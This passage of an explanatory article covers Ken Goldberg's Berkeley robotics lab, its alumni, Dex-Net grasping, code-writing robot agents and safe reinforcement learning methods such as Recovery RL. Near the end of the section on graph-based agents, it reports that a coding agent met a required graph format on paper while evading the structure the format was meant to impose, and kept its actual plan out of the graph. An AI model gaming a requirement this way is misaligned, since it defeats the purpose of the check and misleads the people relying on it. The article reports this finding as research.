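# Ken Goldberg's students and collaborators and their influence on robot learning and safe reinforcement learning

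## Goldberg's laboratory, its students and its collaborators

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs AUTOLAB, a laboratory that studies how robots grasp, move and handle objects. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1990, taught at the University of Southern California and came to Berkeley in 1995. His early work applied geometry to factory problems, and one of his algorithms lets a robot turn a polygonal part to a known orientation without any sensor. In 1994, he and his colleagues built the first robot that the public could operate over the internet, according to *Ken Goldberg*, a biography from CITRIS, a University of California research institute. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in February 2026, citing his work on industrial parts. He has advised 60 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers and hundreds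 of undergraduates, according to *The Art of Grasping*, a magazine profile reposted by Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

Much of AUTOLAB's work on robot learning follows three lines. Jeff Mahler worked on grasping, first on the Dex-Net project and then at Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting robots. Brijen Thananjeyan and Ashwin Balakrishna worked on safe reinforcement learning, in which robots learn by trial and error while limiting the damage they do. Ryan Hoque worked on robots that call a person for help and learn from what the person does. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, Berkeley professors with their own research groups, collaborated on some of this work.

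### How a robot learns a task

For years, AUTOLAB has used flattening a crumpled cloth as a test. In the version that Thananjeyan describes in a doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (2022), a camera above the table gives the robot a 100-by-100-pixel image. The robot responds with four numbers, two for the point where it pinches the cloth and two for the direction and length of the pull. The rule that turns the image into those numbers is the robot's *policy*, usually a neural network. The policy π takes an observation o and returns an action a = π(o). Learning means adjusting the network until its pulls flatten the cloth.

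One way to do this is *imitation learning*, in which the policy copies a supervisor. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which a person performs the task while a computer records each image o with the person's action a\*. Training then adjusts π so that π(o) is as close as possible to a\* across the recordings. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried this on a real robot with a harder version of the task, in which the robot had to smooth the cloth, line its corners up with the workspace, and then fold it into a triangle. They recorded 20 demonstrations and turned them into ten times as many training examples by rotating and rescaling the images, changing the brightness and adding noise. The cloned policy still wasn't precise enough to line up the corners.

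More demonstrations would help, but Hoque (2024), in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, describes a deeper weakness of behaviour cloning. The training images come only from situations that the human reached. The robot's small errors take it into other situations, such as a cloth left oddly twisted by a bad pull, where it has nothing to copy. One remedy is to let a person take over at such moments and add the correction to the training data. Roboticists call that period of human control an *intervention*.

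*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrator. The robot tries a pull and receives a numerical reward, which for cloth might be the increase in the share of the table it covers. Over T pulls the robot collects rewards r₁ to r_T, and training changes the policy to raise the expected total, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. To find out which pulls are good, the robot has to try some that turn out to be bad. A bad pull on a cloth wastes a little time, but a bad move by an arm that can break things can do more harm. Thananjeyan gives this as the reason most impressive results in reinforcement learning had, as of 2022, stayed inside simulators.

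*Safe reinforcement learning* aims to learn a task well while entering few unsafe states *during* training. A robot that collides a hundred times while learning fails this standard, even if it behaves perfectly afterwards. Thananjeyan defines an unsafe state as one that indicates behaviour the user does not want, such as a broken object or an arm inside a forbidden zone. Entering one is a *constraint violation*, which in the thesis is generally serious enough to end the attempt and bring in a person to reset the equipment.

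A simulator avoids the breakage and also makes it easier to label training images. AUTOLAB's simulated cloth is a grid of 16 by 16 points joined by springs. The program has the position of every corner, so a short hand-written rule (pull each corner towards its place on the table) can act as the supervisor and label any number of images. The learner sees only the image, not the corner positions. The difficulty comes after training, because no simulated cloth behaves quite like a real one. Thananjeyan and colleagues imitated that gap by moving a trained policy into a second simulator, with weaker springs, different colours and a finer grid of 25 by 25 points, and measuring how fast it could adapt.

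### Mentoring inside the laboratory

UC Berkeley's *Lab Manager (9602C)*, a June 2026 job advertisement for AUTOLAB, lists about four postdocs, eight PhD students and up to 25 undergraduates, who share eight to ten robot arms. The theses show that the PhD students do much of the teaching, as one would expect with roughly three undergraduates to each PhD student.

Hoque joined as a third-year undergraduate in 2018, knowing, by his own account, virtually nothing about robotics research. Daniel Seita, then a PhD student whom Goldberg advised jointly with the computer scientist John Canny, taught him. After a few months Hoque felt out of his depth and doubted that he was suited to research, but Seita persuaded him to stay and helped him get past the problems he was stuck on. Seita had come into robotics in a similar way, with help from Mahler and Florian Pokorny on a first paper at Berkeley.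 Balakrishna, two years ahead of Hoque, began working with him in 2019 and was his closest collaborator from 2020 to 2022. Hoque writes that much of his thesis grew out of their conversations and would not have been possible without Balakrishna. He credits Goldberg with taking a chance on an undergraduate, guiding the choice of problems and returning detailed comments on several drafts of every paper and talk.

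By the end of his PhD, Hoque was mentoring students himself. He and Gaurav Datta, one of the students he thanks, share first authorship of a 2023 paper about robot fleets that learn from several human supervisors with different habits.

Balakrishna's CV (2025) lists 17 undergraduate and master's students whom he mentored at AUTOLAB between 2018 and 2022. Eight of them, including Hoque and Letian (Max) Fu, went on to a PhD: four at Stanford, three at Berkeley and one at Georgia Tech. Six went to companies, and the other three continued earlier degrees at Berkeley. The CV's publication list is better evidence than these destinations because it records the students' work. Fifteen of the 17 are Balakrishna's co-authors, and eleven are listed first on at least one paper. Undergraduates in the laboratory were evidently running projects, some of them before they had applied to graduate school.

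It is harder to say how much of their later success the mentoring explains. The 2026 advertisement describes undergraduates whose grade averages all exceed 3.8 out of 4, and students like that do well in many places. Acknowledgements and CVs are also written to be positive, and someone who left the laboratory disappointed would have little reason to appear in either.

Thananjeyan's thesis closes with a chapter of lessons, which include keeping the overall aim in view and starting with ideas that look obvious, since even those turn out to hide surprises. Thananjeyan also regrets not having tried the algorithms on a wider range of real robots, though the pandemic was part of the reason. During experiments on real robots, Thananjeyan had to stay close by in case something went badly wrong, but was idle most of the time. This raised the question of whether one person could look after several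 robots at once. The thesis sketches the problem with m robots, a smaller number n of humans and a rule for deciding which robot to help first. Hoque, Thananjeyan, Abbeel and others formalized the problem in the Fleet-DAgger paper of the same year.

Thananjeyan's first lesson is to collaborate, especially with people who have different training. Thananjeyan joined AUTOLAB in early 2016 and in 2018 also joined the group of Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who became joint adviser. According to the thesis, Thananjeyan wrote twelve conference and journal papers with Balakrishna, whose CV lists the same number, excluding workshop papers. The two share first authorship on four of them, including the paper on Recovery RL, their best-known safe learning method. Thananjeyan remembers "bouncing terrible ideas off you every single day" until the ideas began to make sense.

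All this makes credit difficult to divide. A paper on LazyDAgger, a method for deciding when a robot should hand control to a person, is a chapter of both Thananjeyan's thesis and Hoque's. Some of the central ideas also came from outside the laboratory. The first part of Thananjeyan's thesis depends on a *safe set*, which there means the states from which an earlier version of the policy has already finished the task. A robot that can always get back to one of these states has a way out of trouble. Thananjeyan takes the framework from Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli, control theorists who had developed it for tasks that a machine repeats many times. Both of them co-wrote one of the resulting papers, and Borrelli sat on the thesis committee. Their method assumed a known model of the machine, and Goldberg's students adapted it for robots that have to learn how they move.

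### Where the alumni went

Mahler finished his PhD in 2018 and founded Ambi Robotics with Goldberg and three other Berkeley graduates. Robotics and Automation News (2025) quoted him in January 2025 as the company's chief technology officer. Thananjeyan joined the company as a research scientist in February 2022, a few months before leaving Berkeley, according to The Org's *Brijen Thananjeyan*. That source is an undated staff directory entry, so it is weak evidence for where Thananjeyan works today. The move also does not show that Ambi's robots use safe reinforcement learning.

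Balakrishna has changed jobs more often. An older version of his CV lists him at Nuro, a self-driving company, in 2022 and 2023, applying reinforcement learning to planning vehicle motion. He then worked at the Toyota Research Institute and Google DeepMind, and in 2025 he joined Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds general-purpose models for robots. He was still there in April 2026, when he told a reporter, in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, that the company's latest model had surprised him. He said he could usually guess what a model would be able to do from its training data.

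His research moved away from safe sets as he changed employers, and since 2023 he has worked mainly on vision-language-action models. These are *foundation models* for robots: large networks, trained on broad data, that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. He has kept his ties to the laboratory, and in 2025 he published a paper with Goldberg, Fu and others on storing and handling large robot datasets. Fu had by then become Goldberg's PhD student. The title of Fu's dissertation, as given in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), runs from "Trajectory Pre-training" to "Coding Agents", which are AI programs that write a robot's control code.

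Hoque next turned to the shortage of data identified in the 2024 thesis. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published by Apple, presents a large collection of first-person video of people handling objects, recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset. The approach collects data without robots, whereas Hoque's doctoral work relied on robots already at work and people standing by to correct them.

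Other former members of the lab became professors. Seita is an assistant professor at USC, where Goldberg also began teaching, and directs a robot manipulation laboratory. Hoque's 2024 thesis already refers to him as a professor there, and also thanks "Prof." Daniel Brown, a former AUTOLAB postdoc. By 2021, two earlier postdocs had faculty posts, Roy Fox at UC Irvine and Minho Hwang at DGIST in South Korea.

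### Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan

Abbeel works on reinforcement learning and on robots that learn from demonstrations. He co-founded Covariant, which makes software for warehouse picking robots and so competes in much the same market as Ambi. Amazon hired him and other Covariant founders in 2024, and in December 2025 it put him in charge of its research on frontier AI models.

Abbeel began working with Goldberg well before the students in this account. In 2010 they and Jur van den Berg, among others, used imitation learning to teach a pair of surgical robot arms to trace a figure eight and to tie a knot with both hands. A person first guided the arms through each motion several times. Software combined the recordings into one smooth path, and the arms then repeated it at increasing speed, using the errors of each run to correct the next. They became seven to ten times faster than the best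 human-guided run. Abbeel and Goldberg also published together on motion planning, the calculation of a path that gets an arm to its target without hitting anything. About a decade later, Thananjeyan's thesis again used figure eights and knots as tests on a real robot.

Abbeel contributed to safe reinforcement learning independently of AUTOLAB. He co-wrote *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which Thananjeyan cites among methods that build the task and the safety limits into a single policy. Recovery RL instead uses a second policy to get out of danger.

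Dragan studies how robots should behave around people, including how to infer what a person wants from that person's actions. In 2024 she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which involves making AI systems do what people intend. With AUTOLAB she wrote a 2016 paper, led by Michael Laskey and co-written by Mahler, on reducing the work a person must do to supervise a learning robot. A 2021 paper she wrote with Brown, Balakrishna, Goldberg and others dealt with uncertainty about what reward a robot should pursue.

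Abbeel and Dragan both sat on Hoque's thesis committee, along with Goldberg, who chaired it, and the roboticist Shuran Song. Dragan's undergraduate course on artificial intelligence and Abbeel's course on robotics had first got Hoque interested in the field. The courses are clearer evidence of their influence on him than the committee seats, since committee members may do little more than read and approve a thesis.

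## Robot grasping, from Dex-Net to Ambi Robotics and code-writing agents

A robot picking up an unfamiliar object has to decide where to put its gripper from one incomplete view, using a slightly inaccurate camera and motors. In the mid-2010s roboticists had two main ways to do this. They could calculate a grasp from an *analytic model* (equations for geometry, force and friction), but this required the object's exact shape and position, which a camera rarely supplies. Or they could train robots on real attempts, which was slow. One team ran up to 14 robots for more than two months to record 800,000 attempts, as Mahler, Liang and colleagues noted in *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017). Their own project, Dex-Net (short for Dexterity Network), used the equations to label millions of simulated examples and then trained a neural network on them.

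### How Dex-Net 2.0 chooses a grasp

The method starts with 1,500 3D computer models of objects, rescaled to fit between a gripper's two jaws. For each object, a program proposes up to 100 grasps by searching for pairs of points on opposite sides where the jaws can squeeze towards each other without slipping.

The program then scores each grasp by repeatedly shifting the object and the gripper a little, varying the friction, and calculating how well the grasp would hold. As a simplified example, if a grasp around the middle of a bottle holds in 87 of 100 random perturbations, it scores 0.87. A grasp near the cap might hold only when the positions and friction are favorable, say in 20 of 100, and score 0.20.

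Mahler and colleagues used a finer measure than this count. For each perturbation, they calculated how strong a push or twist the grasp could resist, then averaged the results. They labeled a grasp "yes" if its average exceeded a fixed threshold and the gripper didn't hit the object or the table, and "no" otherwise. About 21% of the training examples had a "yes" label.

At work, the robot has no computer model of the object in front of it, only a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance from the camera. So the program also rendered 6.7 million simulated depth images, each centred on one grasp and lined up with the jaws, and attached that grasp's label. From these the network learned to estimate

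Q(u, y) = P(S = 1 | u, y),

the probability that grasp u deserves a "yes" (S = 1) given the image y. In other words, it learned to guess from a single noisy view the result of a calculation that had needed the whole shape.

On the real robot, the camera takes one depth image and the program generates several hundred candidate grasps. The network scores them all, and the arm carries out the highest-Q grasp it can reach without a collision. Planning takes about 0.8 seconds.

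### The robot trials

To test this, an operator who did not know which method was running shook an object in a box and tipped it onto a table. A grasp counted as a success if the robot still held the object after lifting, carrying and shaking it.

On eight 3D-printed objects with deliberately awkward shapes, a network trained on those shapes in simulation succeeded in 93% of 80 trials. A method that matched the camera's view to a library of known shapes and looked up a stored grasp succeeded in 95% but took three times as long. With 80 trials each, the difference in success rates means little. On ten household objects that were new to both methods, the network succeeded in 80% of 50 trials and the matching method in 52%. Mahler and colleagues also trained a network on 400 real grasps instead of simulated ones, and it succeeded in 68% of trials on the new objects.

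They then tested the robot on 40 household objects, including some with hinges and some made of cloth, using a slower search for the best grasp. It succeeded in 94 of 100 trials. The network had rated 69 of the 100 grasps more likely than not to work, and 68 of those did. Reliable ratings are useful because a robot that finds no good grasp can push the object somewhere better first. Most failures came from thin parts that the depth camera missed and gaps too narrow for the jaws. Each object in these trials also lay alone on the table, but objects in a warehouse are rarely separated like this.

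Dex-Net 4.0, published in January 2019, picked objects from heaps and added a second gripper that used suction. Mahler explained in CITRIS's *New Ambidextrous Robot May Redefine The Warehouse* that a suction cup cannot seal against porous things such as clothing, and jaws cannot always reach both sides of a tool or toy. According to an extract from the paper on Ambi Robotics' website, the team trained a separate network for each gripper but scored both on the same scale, so the robot could use whichever gripper had the better grasp. After training on 5 million simulated images, the system cleared bins of up to 25 new objects with more than 95% reliability, at over 300 picks an hour, according to the project page, Berkeley Automation's *dex net*.

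For comparison, MIT Technology Review reported around 2018 that people make 400 to 600 picks an hour, while the best robots in an Amazon contest had made 70 to 95. Goldberg predicted at the time that robots would match or beat people within five years. He also warned that these rates depend on the robot, the sensor and especially the objects, so the contest robots and Dex-Net are not strictly comparable.

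By 2026 Goldberg's own laboratory was using newer grasping networks. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot programming that Goldberg co-wrote, names three: Contact-GraspNet, GraspGen and M2T2. Dex-Net 2.0 considered only grasps from directly above, whereas Contact-GraspNet can propose a grasp from any direction. The procedure of proposing many grasps, ranking them and trying the best is still in use, but this alone does not show that the newer networks descend from Dex-Net.

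### Ambi Robotics and the need for real data

The company grew out of a 2018 demonstration for Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. According to the magazine profile reposted by Ambi Robotics, one of Bezos's assistants tossed in a shoe, which the team had never tried, and the robot picked it up. That night the team agreed to form a company. It started in 2019, with Stephen McKinley, David Gealy and Matt Matl as the other three founders. The founders reused their own laboratory work directly, training the company's sorting software on Dex-Net's open data combined with the company's own.

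Parcels suited the method because most are fairly flat and smooth, so a suction cup can hold them. Bags were harder. Goldberg said in AIhub's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026) that Ambi had trained its original system on 3D models found on the internet, and that the training did not include bags, which deform in ways that are very hard to model. Perturbing a rigid model a hundred times covers errors in position and friction, but not how a half-empty plastic bag folds under a suction cup. The robots recorded their attempts to pick up bags in warehouses and, by Goldberg's account, have since learned to do it "very effectively".

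Ambi's main use of this data so far is PRIME-1, a foundation model for warehouse robots announced in January 2025. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg describe its two stages of training in *PRIME-1*, a company blog post. In the first, the model learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another's, using 20 million unlabeled images. In the second, they adapted it to particular jobs, including judging distances and choosing where to place the suction cups. The images came from about 20,000 of the 200,000 hours of robot operation the company had collected by then, and cost and computing power kept it from using more.

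They report that PRIME-1 judged distances with 19% less error than the company's previous best model and, when choosing picks, predicted the chance that a grasp would succeed with 16% less error. The second figure was measured on stored images, so it does not mean that the robots dropped 16% fewer parcels. When the researchers did the first stage on public image collections instead of Ambi's own, the error in judging distances was 23% higher. That supports their case for warehouse data, although they do not state whether the two sets were equally large.

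All these figures come from the company, and all three writers work for it or helped found it. The same caution applies to its reported scale of over 80 sorting machines by January 2025 and more than 100 million parcels sorted. According to the magazine profile, the machines still fall short of "universal picking", the ability to handle an unpredictable range of objects.

### The data gap

Goldberg (2025) draws on this experience to make a general argument about robotics in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. He starts by noting that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. Training robots instead requires video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of it.

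Goldberg sees problems with three ways to get more data. People can steer robots by remote control, but that is slow. Simulation works well for flying and walking but less well for grasping, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise hand and object movements from it. That leaves data from robots that already do paid work. Customers will pay for these robots only if they are reliable now, and Goldberg thinks the way to make them reliable is to combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which means separate modules, built on geometry and physics, that an engineer can test and repair one at a time. The robots then collect data, improve, and move on to related tasks, as Ambi's did when they went from sorting parcels to stacking them.

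Goldberg agrees that learning from data will win eventually, so the dispute is largely about timing. Speakers made the case for the other side in a live debate he moderated at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) records the debate and appeared in *Science Robotics* on the same day as his essay. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued that physical models fail outside controlled settings and that some tasks, such as folding laundry, have no adequate model. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its training data grew, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

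Leslie Kaelbling answered that systems without models may work until they suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where safety matters. Aude Billard said that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce and the variety of tasks is endless. Animesh Garg favoured a hybrid, and Tedrake himself expected to need both data and models.

The arithmetic is the weakest part of Goldberg's case. The wait would be 100,000 years only if people kept collecting data at the 2025 rate and a capable robot needed as much data as a chatbot, which he assumes without argument. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a roboticist who used to favour modular methods, explains why the rate is rising. A kit with four robot arms now costs about what one arm used to, and hand-held tools let people record useful data without a robot. Goldberg's own estimate has also changed. In September 2026 he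 told AIhub that robotics had 10 to 100 years of data. That figure covers the whole field, not just its largest dataset, but it still leaves robotics short by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

His proposed remedy may also be limited, because if public images helped PRIME-1 less than Ambi's own images did, parcel data may do little for a robot that cooks or cleans. He gives two examples of success, Ambi and Waymo. He knows Ambi firsthand but has a stake in it, and he relies on what others have told him about the methods behind Waymo's robot taxis.

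### Robots that run on written programs

Goldberg had wanted for years to combine engineering and learning but, by his own account, did not know how. In late 2025, his students suggested doing so by having a language model write the robot's program.

The idea already had a connection to the laboratory. Jacky Liang, the second author of Dex-Net 2.0, had gone on to Google, where Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave a language model a list of available routines, a few worked examples and a new instruction. The model replied with a short program, which the robot ran. For the instruction "put the mug on the tray", such a program might look like this (an illustration, with invented names):

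```
mug = find_object("mug")
tray = find_object("tray")
for grasp in plan_grasps(mug):
    move_to(grasp)
    close_gripper()
    if holding_something():
        break
    open_gripper()
lift()
move_above(tray)
open_gripper()
```

Here `find_object` runs a trained vision model, `plan_grasps` runs a grasping network of the kind Dex-Net pioneered, and `move_to` runs a conventional motion planner. The language model supplies the order of the steps and the rule for retrying. An engineer can read and correct the resulting code.

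Liang and colleagues compared the method with a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, using a simulated table of coloured blocks and bowls. On spatial-reasoning instructions that were new to both systems, the method succeeded 62% of the time, while the trained policy almost never succeeded. The trained policy did better on familiar instructions. The method could do only what its routines allowed, and it failed on requests much more complex than its examples, such as building a house from the blocks. Goldberg thinks the idea did not catch on at first because the language models of 2022 were not good enough at programming.

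By late 2025 the models were much better. Letian (Max) Fu, working with NVIDIA researchers, wanted to measure how well they now performed and how much of the earlier success had come from convenient routines written by people. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. Seven of the researchers wrote programs for the same tasks, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that with a single attempt and only basic routines, though the comparison favored the researchers, who could debug their programs first. The models' success rate rose steadily as the routines handled more of each task, so the earlier results owed a good deal to human design.

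Fu and colleagues then built an agent, CaP-Agent0, which can check the outcome of its program and try again. It receives a written description of what has changed in the scene, because raw camera images made the models' programs worse. It also uses nine helper functions derived from earlier successful programs, and merges several draft programs into one. It matched or beat the human-written code on four of the seven tasks. Fu and colleagues also compared it with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on 30 tasks altered from a standard set, and neither came close to the success rate a warehouse would require. When the instruction named a different object from usual, the agent succeeded in 14% to 18% of trials and π0.5 in at most 1%. When objects had swapped places, π0.5 did better on two of the three groups of tasks.

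Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MobiAgent*, later concluded that grasping, the problem Dex-Net addressed, is CaP-X's bottleneck. They compared CaP-X on a simulated mobile robot with their own system, which uses trained policies for each skill. In ten attempts to fetch a radio, CaP-X reached it every time but picked it up only twice. In ten attempts with a soda can, it reached the can nine times and picked it up eight times. MobiAgent picked up the radio nine times and the can all ten. The radio results support their conclusion, but the can results hardly do, and ten trials per task is very few. In Fu and colleagues' own 25 trials, the CaP-X agent picked up the radio 56% of the time. They traced many failures in this task to robots that drove too close and lost sight of the radio, so the grasping network may not be the only cause.

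### From programs to graphs

Longer tasks also caused trouble, because as a program grew, the language model would fix one part and break another. Goldberg credits the solution to a student, Eric Chen, evidently the Kaiyuan Chen who is first author of *GaP* (Graph-as-Policy). The agents build a graph instead of one long program. Each node is a single operation, such as finding an object or planning a grasp, and the connections carry results from one node to the next or choose between branches. Different agents can work on different parts, and ordinary software checks that the parts fit together before the robot moves.

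The system then tests the graph in simulation, with the objects in varied positions, and the agents revise it based on what went wrong. In a popcorn-making task, the first graph succeeded 33% of the time, and most failures happened because the robot didn't grasp the pan. The agents changed the grasping method, directed the vision model to the handle and adjusted where the robot should place the pan. The success rate rose to 94% in simulation, and the real robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Once the graph is finished, the robot runs it without the agents.

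In a grocery-picking task on a real robot, Chen and colleagues report 25 successes in 25 trials, compared with 8 in 25 for TiPToP, a system built around a conventional planner. Their graphs also scored far higher than CaP-X in simulation, but they call that comparison unfair because their system receives the shapes of the objects and the layout of the workspace in advance. That assumption is reasonable in a factory but not in a home. They also say that reliability is below industrial levels and that speed is even further off, averaging 67 seconds per pick-and-place when industry expects about seven.

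Other researchers took up the method within months. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) has language models write robot policies in GaP's format. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), on robotic surgery, describes itself as part of a line of work from Code as Policies through CaP-X to GaP. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses GaP as a baseline on assembly tasks for an agent that controls the robot throughout the task and adjusts to what it sees. That agent was quicker and cheaper on two of the tasks when the full cost of preparing GaP's programs was counted against each successful run. But a finished program can run again with no further language-model costs, so GaP compares more favourably when a robot repeats one job all day.

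The most awkward finding for GaP comes from *TAMPAgent* (2026), which ran the original graph software with a different coding agent. In the episodes it inspected, the agent complied with the required graph format but avoided the structure that the format was meant to impose. The agent used a single all-purpose graph that looked at the scene, performed one action and looked again. It ran this graph up to 179 times in an episode and kept the actual plan in its own conversation.

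## Safe reinforcement learning by Thananjeyan and Balakrishna

GaP's agents make most of their mistakes in simulation, before the real robot moves, but a robot that uses reinforcement learning on real hardware has to make some of its mistakes in the real world. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

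In this work, a robot is "safe" if it rarely enters the physical states that a person has marked as unsafe. The method doesn't check whether the person listed the right harms or chose a good task. In discussions of AI more generally, "safety" often also includes whether a system's goals are acceptable.

Thananjeyan and Balakrishna tried two approaches to safe reinforcement learning. One keeps the robot within reach of states from which it has already succeeded, and the other trains it on examples of failure.

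### Staying close to past successes

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) starts with demonstrations that are safe but inefficient. The states in these successful runs form the first safe set. At each step, the program samples many short sequences of movements and uses neural networks trained on the robot's own data to predict where each would lead. The predictions are uncertain, so it makes several for each sequence. It discards a sequence if too many of the predicted runs break a constraint, or if any ends too far from the safe set. The robot makes the first movement of the best remaining sequence and plans again. It can leave the safe set as long as it has a plan to return, and each new success enlarges the set.

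They tested SAVED on a da Vinci research robot, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are hard to control precisely. One arm learned to wind a thread around the other as part of tying a knot, while the second arm followed a hand-written program. With SAVED, the robot succeeded in over 75% of its attempts during about an hour of training, compared with less than 5% for the other learning methods. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials and completed the learned part in about 22 steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations. The constraints kept the arm within a centimetre of the demonstrated paths, so the robot only learned to perform a known motion faster.

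SAVED uses distance to determine whether a state is close to the safe set, which works for a short list of positions and speeds but not for camera images. In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) compressed each image into 32 numbers and trained a classifier to predict whether the state belonged to the safe set. On the surgical robot, LS3 learned to guide a cable to a target without the cable or the arm hitting an obstacle. It became faster than its demonstrator and broke the constraint less often than two other methods, neither of which learned the task.

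One of those methods used Recovery RL, and its comparison with LS3 in simulation was less one-sided. When pushing blocks across a table, LS3 succeeded in 65% of training episodes and violated a constraint in 11%. The Recovery RL version succeeded in 47% and violated a constraint in 5%. Violation rates are hard to interpret without success rates, because a robot that makes little progress spends less time near danger. Wilcox and colleagues explain the Recovery RL version's lower violation rate this way.

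SAVED and LS3 both assume a task that someone can demonstrate and that has nearly the same start and the same goal every time. Recovery RL instead needs examples of failure. It doesn't depend on demonstrations of success, although some of its experiments used them to speed up learning.

### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL gives the robot two policies. The *task policy* learns to collect reward without a separate penalty for danger, and the *recovery policy* learns only to reduce danger. Another network, the *safety critic*, estimates how risky each proposed action is. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward R whose risk at the start stays below a threshold ε:

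π\* = argmax R^π, subject to Q_risk(s₀, a₀) ≤ ε.

Here Q_risk(s, a) is the discounted probability of a future violation if the robot takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual, including any recovery. The critic learns it from a recursive equation:

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ · E[Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})].

The term c_t is 1 if state s_t violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A violation scores 1 and ends the attempt. Any other state-action pair scores γ times the expected score one step later. Training moves the network's estimate of the left side towards the right side, so the effect of a recorded collision gradually spreads back to the steps that led to it.

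One of the simulated navigation tasks uses γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3. An action that is certain to cause a violation three steps later scores 0.8³ = 0.512. This exceeds the threshold ε, so the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. If the violation is six steps away, the action scores 0.8⁶ = 0.262, and the task policy keeps control. A 50% chance of a violation three steps away scores almost the same, 0.256, so a low score can mean that a violation is unlikely or just that it is some way off.

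Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. In the model-free version, a network learns to output an action with a low risk score. In the model-based version, the robot learns to predict the results of its movements and searches for a sequence that keeps the risk low.

An untrained critic would need many collisions to become useful, so they first trained it and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the surgical robot, they repeatedly placed the arm somewhere in the workspace and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. This produced 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained violations. The method still requires collisions, but they happen under supervision and before the robot starts exploring.

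Switching between policies creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes moving left into an obstacle and the recovery policy moves the arm right. If the result were recorded under "right", as it ordinarily would be, the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes "left". Thananjeyan and colleagues instead record the result under "left" when training the task policy. The task policy then treats the recovery policy as part of its environment and can learn to avoid proposals that trigger unhelpful recovery actions. The critic still learns from the action the robot took.

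### Tests and weaknesses

The six simulated tasks were three navigation problems, a maze seen through a camera, and two tasks in which a gripper had to pull out a red block without toppling its neighbours. In the second block task, the gripper also had to avoid a moving arm. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe methods, running each method with ten random seeds (separate training runs with different random choices). The earlier methods build safety into the training of a single policy, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward after each violation.

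Thananjeyan and Balakrishna scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation.

On the real surgical robot, Recovery RL had to move the tip of the arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Its ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count, was 3 times better than the next best. But the experiment included only two competing methods, one of which ignored safety, and only three runs per method. Robots with similar ratios can also differ greatly in how much they achieve. For example, 10 successes with no violations score 11, while 100 successes with 10 violations score about 9. The separate counts are more reassuring, because Recovery RL was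 generally both more successful and safer on the real robot.

In the first block task, they removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Without pretraining, performance fell sharply, and without relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm. Cutting the pretraining data from 20,000 steps to 1,000 reduced performance only a little, so the method needs examples of violations, but perhaps not many.

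The model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one in the block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead compensates for errors in the critic's scores. They offer no guarantee of safety when the robot's dynamics are unknown, which is the case the method is meant for. Earlier control methods gave stronger safety guarantees, but only by assuming an approximate model of the robot and a region already known to be safe.

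In most of the simulated tasks with violations, the recovery policy was usually already in control when they happened. In the first block task, this was true of at least 95% of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't escape. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the robot could call a person at that point, an idea close to their laboratory's work on human takeover. Their real-robot results are less encouraging because the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations. The critic had failed to detect the danger, so the robot would not have called anyone.

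### When the robot is unsure what people want

Recovery RL takes the reward and the list of unsafe states as given. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), by Javed, Brown and colleagues including Balakrishna, Dragan and Goldberg, addresses uncertainty about the reward itself. A few demonstrations usually fit many possible rewards, so a robot that maximizes just one of them may learn behavior nobody wanted.

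Their method, PG-BROIL, keeps a list of possible rewards, each with a probability. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

λ · E[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[v(π, R)],

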